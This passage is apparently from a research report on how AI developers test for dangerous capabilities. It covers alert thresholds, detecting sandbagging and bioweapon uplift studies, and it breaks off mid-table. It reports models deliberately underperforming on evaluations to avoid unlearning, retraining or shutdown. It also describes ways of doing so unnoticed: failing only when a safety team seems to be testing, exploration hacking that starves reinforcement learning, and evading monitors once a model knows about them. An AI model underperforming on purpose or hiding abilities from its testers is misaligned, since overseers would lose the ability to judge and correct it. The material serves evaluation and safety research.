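Under the current version, 3.1, an alert threshold is a warning that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind can base the warning on expert judgement as well as test scores. It sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, and it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer too small. Outsiders can't work out whether the buffer is large enough, because there is no fixed interval between assessments and no stated distance between the alert thresholds and the critical levels.

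| Policy | When to test again | Size of buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | After 4 times the effective compute, and every three months | 6 times |
| Anthropic 2.0 (2024) | After 4 times the effective compute, or six months of better elicitation | No number |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 (2024) | After 6 times the effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate" |
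| Google DeepMind 2.0 (2025) | Regularly, and for an exceptional increase in ability | No number |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (2026) | Before a new model's first release, and after a material change | "Marginally" below the critical level |

Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels, like alert thresholds, sit below the critical levels. Reaching an alert threshold is a sign that a critical level may be near, whereas a model at a tracked level could already contribute to significant harm. The company therefore has to assess the remaining risk and apply proportionate safeguards.

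The tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers the same kinds of attacker as the critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, welcomes the earlier action but objects that the two levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that Google DeepMind does not explain the boundary between them. Cyberattacks have no tracked level, so the alert threshold is the only formal line below the critical level, and several Gemini models have reached it.

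### The Gemini models that reached an alert threshold

The cases from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro all concern cyberattacks, except for one that concerns weapons.

| Model | Alert threshold reached | Google DeepMind's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyberattacks | Below the critical level |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyberattacks | Below the critical level |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | At first could not rule out the critical level; later judged the model to be below it |
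| Gemini 3 Pro | Cyberattacks | Below the critical level; safeguards continue |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyberattacks | Below the critical level; safeguards continue |

Gemini 3 Pro is the best documented of these cases. Google DeepMind gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each cybersecurity challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Two of the 11 hard challenges it solved had an unintended shortcut. The company's experts read the records, decided that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them. Allowing many attempts and counting these two challenges both made the test more likely to trigger a warning, which is the right direction for an early-warning test to err.

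The company had expected this set to become too easy for models and had commissioned a harder one. Each of the old challenges posed a single obstacle, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. The 13 new ones each simulated a whole attack, in which the model had to find a target, break in, map the network and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google DeepMind took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

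The alert worked as it should, because a model that reached it got a harder test. But the conclusion depended on another failed test, and the company described the results as preliminary. Even if the 13 challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model that could complete a fifth of such attacks would have about a 5% chance of failing all 13. Counting only complete attacks also hides partial progress through the stages of an attack.

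Google ran additional cyber tests on its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the ConductAtlas archive's account of the summary Google published with the model, reports that the new model also reached that threshold but not the critical level. It adds that a model below an alert threshold counts as acceptably safe. Staying below the alert threshold is therefore enough for a negative finding, so where that threshold is set matters as much as the critical level.

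Gemini 2.5 Deep Think illustrates how Google DeepMind handles uncertainty about whether a model has reached a critical level. The company's later report on Gemini 3 Pro describes a category for models that it "cannot rule out" being at such a level, and the company applies safeguards to them. This resembles Anthropic's old default of treating an unclear result as positive, but version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework does not include the category.

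### Can a developer move the alarm after it sounds?

After a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind may update the threshold "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate" if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and that the model remains "distant" from the critical level. This lets a developer loosen a threshold that its own model has already reached, perhaps while a product is waiting for release.

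The company's reason has some merit. If an alert threshold is set far too low, every later model will reach it, and it will give no further warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the cyber alert threshold, so when Gemini 3 Pro reached it too, the result could not show how much closer the newer model had come to the critical level. A developer in this position needs a new alert threshold nearer that level.

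However, the judgement that a model is far from the critical level is itself a negative finding, and it depends on the same kind of evidence that made the buffer necessary. It also fits poorly with the company's description of alert thresholds as only slightly below the critical levels, because a model that reaches an alert threshold should then be close to the critical level. If the model is far from it, the company misjudged where to put the threshold, and it could misjudge the new position too.

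Earlier rules made such a change harder. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could also replace a test that proved too cautious, but unless it already had the next level of security in place, it first had to pause training and confirm that the model was not close to the next level of risk. It then had to revise the policy, with its board's approval, before training could resume. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind planned to add further assessments if a model was still far from a critical level. That version named the internal councils that might approve the company's response, but version 3.1 names none. The GovAI commentary more broadly criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement and not specifying when outside experts would take part.

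Google DeepMind changed both its alert threshold for weapons and the critical level that the alert warns about. In February 2025, the critical level covered significant help that substantially increased the ability of an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. In September, the company redefined it as help that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that they had sharpened the critical levels to identify the threats that warrant the strictest measures. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold under the old rules, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new ones, even though it did notably better than Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA and showed no significant change in virology troubleshooting.

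Google DeepMind argues that the new method measures likely real-world harm, whereas the old one focused mainly on ability in isolation. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time and left out details an attacker would need, which supports the company's conclusion. The company also kept its safeguards in place, so the change made little immediate difference to users. Still, readers can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old early-warning threshold. Google DeepMind could have settled this by judging the model against both thresholds and publishing both results.

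## How can a tester tell a model that cannot from one that will not?

A safety buffer gives no protection against sandbagging, because a model capable of a dangerous task can deliberately fail an easier one just as easily. Researchers use "sandbagging" for several situations, and testers need different evidence to rule out each.

A developer that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards could instruct or train its model to do badly on certain tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) adds that a developer might also cause this by accident, for instance if it tries to remove a dangerous skill but only hides it. A developer can check its own instructions and training data, but outside testers usually can't, which is why METR had to rely on what OpenAI told it about this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

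A model might also underperform for its own ends, for example to avoid retraining. Nobody has asked for this behaviour, so a tester who looked for an instruction behind it would find none.

Even training meant to draw out an ability can fail. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the model never tries the behaviour that would earn a reward, training can't strengthen it. When a model avoids the behaviour on purpose, researchers call this exploration hacking.

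### What the 2024 experiments showed

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) credits van der Weij and co-authors with the first formal definition of sandbagging. Van der Weij's team showed that prompts or fine-tuning could make language models do badly on chosen tests, such as those for dangerous capabilities, while their general performance held up. The team also fine-tuned a model to score roughly as a weaker model would across a range of tests, which leaves a tester with no odd result to investigate.

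Those models were doing what people had told or trained them to do. In a 2024 test, Apollo Research gave models no goal, only a reason to score low, which was that a high score would lead developers to make them "unlearn" the ability. Its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* says that several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1, sandbagged anyway, and infers that the goal behind this came from their training.

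The motive is less clear than the behaviour. Tice and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet as having underperformed in order to be helpful, and a model might read a warning about high scores as a hint that its user wants a low one. In their own version of the test, Mistral Large had to do its best on 30 school mathematics problems, but came across a developer's note saying that the company would not deploy it if it did too well. It solved two thirds of them. When the researchers deleted a phrase saying that someone was monitoring its answers, it returned to full performance. A few words were enough to switch the behaviour on or off, which doesn't suggest a settled plan.

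To study hidden abilities, researchers need models known to have them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the results with the models' scores when given the password.

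A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on programming and mathematics problems, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with a different password. Poor demonstrations limited how much performance could be recovered, however many were used. When the researchers had only weak demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability, though less reliably. They warned that fine-tuning might fail on skills beyond those of the people writing the demonstrations.

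### The UK auditing games

The researchers in these experiments knew which models were hiding something, but a real tester wouldn't. In 2025 AISI, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a more realistic contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to find them without wrongly flagging the others. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

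The table gives the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had made | Before training access | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A sandbagger that answered like a much smaller model on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | An honest model that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
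| Baobab | An honest model that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | A small honest model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have classified three correctly by calling them all honest. In the first phase, the team said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers.

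Yew was the same small model the team used as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size and found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. A tester who expects a new model to be strong may make the same mistake.

The scores exaggerate the failure a little. To win, the team had to put sandbaggers at 90% or more and honest models at 50% or less, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that this pushed its estimates towards the extremes. Maple and Oak both ended at 49%, so a small change in the estimates would have altered the count. The game also involved only one blue team and two sandbaggers, both built from the same Llama model, so it can't provide a general detection rate.

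The red team trained its sandbaggers directly, as a dishonest developer might. A model that sandbags for its own ends may be easier to catch, because it has to work out when and how to underperform. It may also be harder to unlock, since it could adapt to the tester's efforts.

### Training on correct answers

A tester who fine-tunes a model on demonstrations assumes that the ability is intact and that imitating a few correct answers will bring it out. This worked better than any other method in the auditing games. For each test, the blue team trained a model repeatedly on a single correct solution written by one of Anthropic's Claude models. Cedar then scored higher than it did with its password, and the team correctly changed its verdict.

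The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues did it after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from the password. Training had evidently taught Oak something or removed some other obstacle, so a tester can't use the size of a rise to measure how much a model was hiding.

Fine-tuning can also raise the scores of models that aren't sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to detect sandbagging, but a developer trying to rule out a capability needs only the model's best score. It can use the higher score whether the cause was sandbagging or an ordinary elicitation failure. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the evaluation task itself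 instead of trying to identify sandbaggers first.

The choice of training task matters a lot. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on hacking exercises by 17 points, much as Greenblatt and colleagues would have predicted. Oak sandbagged only on hacking, and training it on reasoning or programming tasks did not change its hacking score. The blue team took this as evidence that Oak was not sandbagging and dropped its suspicion, which had been correct.

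Training the models to stop refusing didn't help either. Their refusals fell to nearly zero, but their scores mostly declined, so a helpful-only model can still sandbag.

A developer also needs a correct solution to train on. It can write one for a multiple-choice question, but it may have no example of a successful attack on a well-defended network or of a major advance in AI research. In that case, it can use reinforcement learning instead, which requires only a way to score the model's attempts.

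### When reinforcement learning finds nothing

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could resist that kind of training. They used GRPO, a method in which the model attempts the same problem several times and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. Training makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

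Suppose the vault model makes eight attempts on the practice safe in each round. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 34% of rounds will contain at least one success to learn from. If the model deliberately keeps its chance at 1 in 10,000, fewer than one round in a thousand will. A model that couldn't open the safe would produce much the same results, with a success rate that stays near zero.

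Jang and colleagues call a failure "exploration hacking" only if the model almost never produces the rewarded behaviour on some set of problems, even though it is able to. They suggest that a tester could show this ability by finding a similar prompt, or a small change to the weights, that makes the behaviour appear.

They worked with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model. When they instructed it to do badly at writing efficient code for AI chips, reinforcement learning restored its normal performance within 100 steps, but when they trained it to do badly, its performance stayed well below normal for more than 500 steps. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the accuracy of a model trained to pick wrong answers rose from 25% (chance) to over 50%. Another model, trained to choose by a fixed rule unrelated to the question, did not improve. The fixed rule made its attempts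 more alike, so there were fewer differences for GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, to compare.

Selective resistance is a greater worry because a model could look normal everywhere else. Jang and colleagues trained a version that normally passed about 65% of programming tests but passed about 20% when it saw a sign that a safety team was testing it. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower score. In a biology test with a search tool, a similar model improved in ordinary use but got worse when a label marked the question as an evaluation, even though training rewarded correct answers.

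Fine-tuning on correct examples worked where reinforcement learning had failed. Ten steps raised the biology model's score on labelled questions from 80% to 98%, and about 100 steps restored the programming model's performance. A developer that has to use reinforcement learning can make resistance harder by giving partial credit, because attempts that pass different numbers of tests then earn different rewards, and GRPO can reinforce the better ones.

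Jang and colleagues modelled their biology experiment on OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss. That training used reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's conclusion depends on gpt-oss having tried during training. The cybersecurity results give that conclusion some independent support, because training on a stronger model's successful runs, which doesn't depend on gpt-oss's own exploration, also added little.

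### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a model's weights normally make it worse. Tice and colleagues reasoned that they might temporarily improve a sandbagging model, if they disrupt the underperformance more easily than the skill it hides. They added noise in small steps, retested the model at each step and divided its best score by its original one. A model that isn't sandbagging should get a ratio near 1.

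| Model and test | Ratio when not sandbagging | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge, told to underperform | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3 Medium, school science, told to underperform | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek 7B, mathematics, password-locked | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, mathematics, given a reason to underperform | 1.08 | 1.52 |
| Cedar and Oak in the auditing games, average | 1.04 | 1.09 |

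In all the 2024 experiments, the average ratio was below 1.15 for honest models and above 1.17 for sandbagging ones. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models it had not seen in training. By that standard, Cedar and Oak both look honest, though the comparison is rough because Taylor and colleagues added noise in a slightly different way. They also found that noise sometimes raised Cedar's scores when it had its password and was hiding nothing. They concluded that the method could not reliably distinguish sandbagging from weak elicitation.

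Jang and colleagues had more success with noise. Their programming model improved briefly on the tests it had been failing on purpose, while its honest performance declined steadily. The results may differ because training had ingrained underperformance more deeply in Cedar, which had learned to imitate a weaker model closely. Noise may not disrupt such a habit any sooner than it disrupts the underlying skills. On difficult tasks, noise may even destroy the skill before it breaks the habit.

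The method is also expensive to use on agents. Tice and colleagues used about 100 noise levels with five sets of random changes at each, or roughly 500 passes through a test. At the $10 a run that AISI reported for its cyber exercises, 500 passes through all 71 would cost about $355,000. A tester could use fewer levels but might then miss the narrow range in which the score rises.

### Reading what the model writes

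A model that plans its failure in writing is easy to catch. The models that Jang and colleagues trained discussed their strategies in their reasoning, and a second AI model could reliably tell them from honest but weaker models by reading either that reasoning or the final answers alone.

This method works only if the plan shows up in the text. Cedar's text contained nothing suspicious for the blue team to find, because training had made its underperformance automatic. The method also repeatedly flagged honest models. One automated reader flagged Baobab as aiming for a middling result, partly because its score of 49.9% was "almost exactly 50%". Mahran also cites a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which a monitor missed 2–6% of successful sandbagging attempts when the models had no information about the monitor and 16–36% when they did.

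Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Transformer reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, without written reasoning. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed about a tenth as much. Deciding to give a wrong answer probably takes less reasoning than solving such a problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations undetected when instructed to, but this result doesn't show whether the model would ever do so without being told.

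Wrong answers can be informative even when the tester has none of the model's reasoning to read. Psychologists who suspect that a patient is faking memory loss use multiple-choice tests. Someone who knows nothing will score at about chance, so someone who scores far below it must know the right answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers, and a guesser has only about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, which gives a score of about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread across positions, so the test did not detect that they were underperforming.

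*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looks for odd patterns across many questions. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. A model that answers hard questions correctly but fails easy ones on a sensitive topic doesn't fit the expected pattern. At a false-alarm rate of 10% on honest runs, this check caught 90% of the runs in which models were told to fail on certain topics. It caught only 35% of the runs in which models underperformed evenly on everything, because the pattern looked normal. A second check, which compared the model's ability on 40 questions with its past record, caught 84% of those runs. Together, the two checks caught at least 94% of every kind of sandbagging in the study.

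These are the best detection rates in the recent work, but the models sandbagged because they were prompted to, and the second check needs a record of the model's past performance from when it was not sandbagging. That check would suit a regulator who wants to know whether a company has changed its product since the last inspection. It would not work on a new model, which has no record, and it would miss a model that has always sandbagged, because the new results would match the old ones.

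Testers can also ask a model whether it is sandbagging. Neither Cedar nor Oak incriminated itself more often than the honest models did. Even a confession would have meant little, because *Did you lie?* (2026) found that the ordinary Llama model from which the red team built Cedar and Oak falsely admitted to sandbagging on 3 of 11 questions, and a smaller Llama model did so on 6. Three models from Google and OpenAI made no false admissions, so the method may work better with some models than with others.

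### Probing internal activations

A tester with access to a model's weights can look at its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. The blue team trained probes to distinguish the activations of a model told to play an honest character from those of a model told to play a dishonest one, hoping that the same difference would appear when a model sandbagged.

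The probes gave Cedar high deception scores across many tests, and lower scores when Cedar had its password. This was the best evidence available in the first phase, but the team didn't trust it enough to act on it. The probes also reacted to double negatives, which had nothing to do with deception. They gave Maple a high score because the team had compared it with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations.

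The probes failed entirely on Oak, scoring it no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. Such a probe works only if the model represents its own underperformance as something like lying, and a model can deliberately fail a hacking exercise without stating anything false. Probes trained after the game on examples of sandbagging also failed to detect Oak's sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to interpret. Cedar and Oak had active features related to errors, hedging and refusal. But the most active feature in the ordinary Llama model concerned explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although it had refused nothing. A tester who didn't know this model was honest might well have concluded that it was hiding its abilities.

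### Do current models recognise tests?

A model has to recognise dangerous-capability tests to sandbag only on them. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is therefore a warning sign, though a model may recognise a test and still perform as well as it can.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests. OpenAI distinguishes metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, from oversight gaming, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The distinction is useful because only oversight gaming makes a score misleading. But OpenAI measures both from what the model writes, so its figures leave out any awareness the model doesn't put into words.

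In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also did slightly worse on some of the biology tests. Mowshowitz worries that it may have sandbagged them, but admits that this worry comes more from a general concern than from the scores. A small drop could equally be due to chance or to changes in training.

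Mowshowitz also expects that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. A model that assumed every request was a test could not underperform only on the real tests, and customers would notice if it did badly at everything. However, it could still hide a dangerous ability without telling tests from real use. If it did badly on every question about pathogens, few customers would find out.

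A model may be able to sandbag without being inclined to. Jang and colleagues tested this inclination by giving leading models different amounts of information about a simulated training run in which a high score would lead to shutdown or retraining. When the instructions included a motive and a strategy, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. Models told only that training was under way mostly answered honestly or withheld answers they considered dangerous.

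In a variation, 12 models found the information in files instead. An AI judge classified 23.3% of responses as exploration hacking with the most information, and 17.9% even with the least. These rates are hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that current models don't do this spontaneously. The researchers say that many models reasoned about training without then lowering their scores, and that the judge relied on that reasoning. Still, a realistic agent will often have access to files about its own situation, so this version is probably the better guide.

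*Propensities Please* (2026) proposes using harmless tasks to test whether a model will sandbag. The model answers data-analysis questions after being told that they measure its ability to falsify research, and that it will lose abilities if it gets more than ten right. It has supposedly got ten right already. Since the task is harmless, testers can measure the model's normal performance without the warning and see whether the warning lowers it. A drop would show that the model is prepared to sandbag, and would make its failures on other tests weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. If the score doesn't drop, the model may not have believed the warning.

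### What behaviour alone cannot show

Mahran's partition theory, published in October 2026, gives a general reason why these methods struggle. It describes a model by a partition of its inputs, in which two inputs belong to the same group if they look the same to the model. The theory's one axiom is that a model's reply depends on an input only through what the model perceives of it. If P(s) is the model's perception of input s, and E is the rule that turns perceptions into replies, then the reply is E(P(s)). So whenever P(s₁) = P(s₂), the model must give the same reply to both inputs.

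Suppose two practice safes differ only by a small mark and need different instructions. A model that can't see the mark must give the same instructions for both, so it gets at least one wrong. A model that gets both right has therefore shown that it can see the mark. But a model that sees the mark can also ignore it and give the same instructions for both safes, and a tester can't distinguish its replies from those of a model that can't see the mark.

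Success therefore sets a lower bound on what a model can distinguish, while failure sets an upper bound only if the model would have used any distinction it could make. Mahran calls such a model cooperative, and argues that any safety case based on behaviour alone has to assume cooperation, which is another form of the earlier effort premise. Harder questions and better tools don't remove the need for this assumption, because a model that exactly imitates a weaker one can keep doing so.

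The practical importance of this result depends on how closely real models fit the theory. The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that the model could find it or carry it out. To do so, the model would have to know how a weaker model answers every question the tester might ask. Cedar suggests that training can produce a convincing imitation, but the small models that favoured certain answer positions suggest that instructions alone may produce a crude one. The theory also excludes models that retain memories between questions, as many agents do.

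Imperfect imitation doesn't solve the tester's problem, however, because an odd mistake shows only that the model differs from the weaker model the tester had in mind. To conclude that the model is hiding something, the tester must know what mistakes honest models make. This is easy to misjudge, as the blue team's suspicion of Yew shows.

Stated informally, the central result is close to a truism, since a tester can't tell two models apart by their replies if the replies are always the same. The result also doesn't imply that sandbagging is likely. A developer with good reason to think that its model tries can still treat a failed test as evidence and lower its estimate of the danger. That reason must come from outside the failed test. It could come from the model's record on tasks like those in *Propensities Please*, or from the way the company trained it.

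The proof applies only to a model that stays the same, so a tester with access to the weights can get around it by fine-tuning the model or adding noise. If the altered model succeeds after one demonstration that doesn't give away the other answers, the original probably had most of the skill already. If it still fails, the tester must also assume that the change would have broken any concealment before concluding that the model lacks the skill. Probes have a similar limit. A probe that separates two inputs proves that the model does too, but a probe that finds no difference may have missed one.

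A developer has all of these options, unlike an outside tester who can only send questions and read replies, but still has to choose the right training task. The blue team had Oak's weights but missed it because they trained the model on reasoning and programming instead of hacking.

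## How have developers tried to rule out help with biological weapons?

Nobody can test whether a model would help someone build a real biological weapon, so every negative finding depends on proxy tasks. In knowledge tests, the model has to answer written questions. In troubleshooting tests, it has to work out how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. In design tests, it has to predict how biological molecules will behave or invent new ones.

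Developers choose tests based on who they worry might misuse the model. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a threshold for helping people with basic training make a known weapon, and a higher one for helping experts make a new one. For beginners, OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Anthropic was less sure in 2025, because some experts it surveyed thought people might overstate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. If those experts are right, a model could fail every troubleshooting test and still give a beginner most of what they need.

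Written tests have become outdated faster than other kinds of tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk saturated quickly. Models mostly scored below human experts on them in early 2023 and now score clearly above them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work with viruses, experts average about 22%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed that score when Anthropic tested its successors in May 2025, so the company could no longer use the test to rule out dangerous capabilities.

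Both companies also test biology much more than the other weapons their thresholds cover. In 2025 Anthropic relied on government partners for all chemical, radiological and nuclear tests. It does not publish the nuclear results. OpenAI uses its biology tests as indicators for chemical weapons too, so it would miss a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology.

### Why Anthropic could not clear Claude Opus 4

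Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. For each model, it had to decide whether the model could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a biological weapon. Anthropic distinguished between rule-out and rule-in evaluations. A low score on a rule-out evaluation places a model below the threshold for giving such help. Rule-in evaluations set a higher bar, and passing one shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations.

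The test closest to the real threat was an uplift study. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic gave the control group only basic internet resources, because the internet is the easiest alternative to a model. The other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

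The table sets the results beside two sets of long virology tasks, in which the model worked as an agent.

| Test | Low enough to rule out | High enough for serious concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift study | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology tasks, first set | Below 50% | Above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology tasks, second set | Below 50% | Above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |

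Uplift in the study is the average score with Claude divided by the average score without it. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of about 2.5. This was below the acceptable limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold.

That was a sensible reading of a small study. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points on both averages. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been almost 2.9 with the same plans from the Opus 4 group.

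No model could have reached the upper line of a fivefold improvement, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, perfect plans would have missed that too, since they would have gained only 75. In that case, the study could show that a model was under the threshold or leave the question open, but it could never show that a model was over the threshold.

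The evidence did not show that Opus 4 was dangerous, either. Every participant made at least one critical error, and Anthropic considers written plans a much weaker proxy than anything involving materials and laboratory work. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the models over three days, thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but they also saw mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

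Anthropic had weaker grounds for clearing Sonnet 4 than for its decision on Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both sets of virology tasks, in a middle range where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. The company relied on the uplift study and Deloitte's questioning, but the study had tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned further tests but did not expect them to change the decision.

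Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4. These include filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related requests, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed the protections and might remove them if later tests showed it was below the threshold. Anthropic had expected this since Sonnet 3.7 and had started building the protections early.

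Two months later, in July 2025, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic's policy at the time had required its precaution, while OpenAI's policy allowed OpenAI to choose.

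The two companies also had different evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers that same month, lists a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. OpenAI has since used laboratory uplift studies, but in September 2026 it still wrote that GPT-6 Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

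### What novices achieved in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

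Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They used a harmless stand-in to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Only 4 of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, either for the three tasks together or for any individual task. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That gap was statistically significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

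So few people finished that the main result can't exclude a fairly large effect. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would more likely than not miss a doubling of the completion rate. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just below the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the two figures measure different things, because Hong and colleagues counted finished laboratory tasks and Anthropic compared marks for a written plan.

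The group with models had a more consistent lead in partial progress. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A real attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that lead into a finished product, or might get stuck at the same later steps as everyone else.

The participants' records suggest why the models helped so little. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used models more did not do measurably better at growing cells. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

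This is the best public evidence that written tests overstated the danger from beginners using 2025 models. A developer could treat it as grounds for relaxing a precautionary rating on a model of that generation. It is much weaker evidence for clearing a 2026 model, because models have improved at desk work such as choosing sequences and materials.

Researchers can update their findings on written and computer-based tasks more cheaply than their findings on lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 10 people from non-science backgrounds answered written biology questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience worked on longer computer tasks. Studies like this can track how much models improve a novice's answers, but researchers still have to test whether the novice can put those answers into practice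 in a lab.

### Four tests for the Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was below this level, because it missed the indicative threshold on all four tests then in use. The table gives the better of the results OpenAI reported for the released and helpful-only versions.

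| What the model has to predict | Astra's score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
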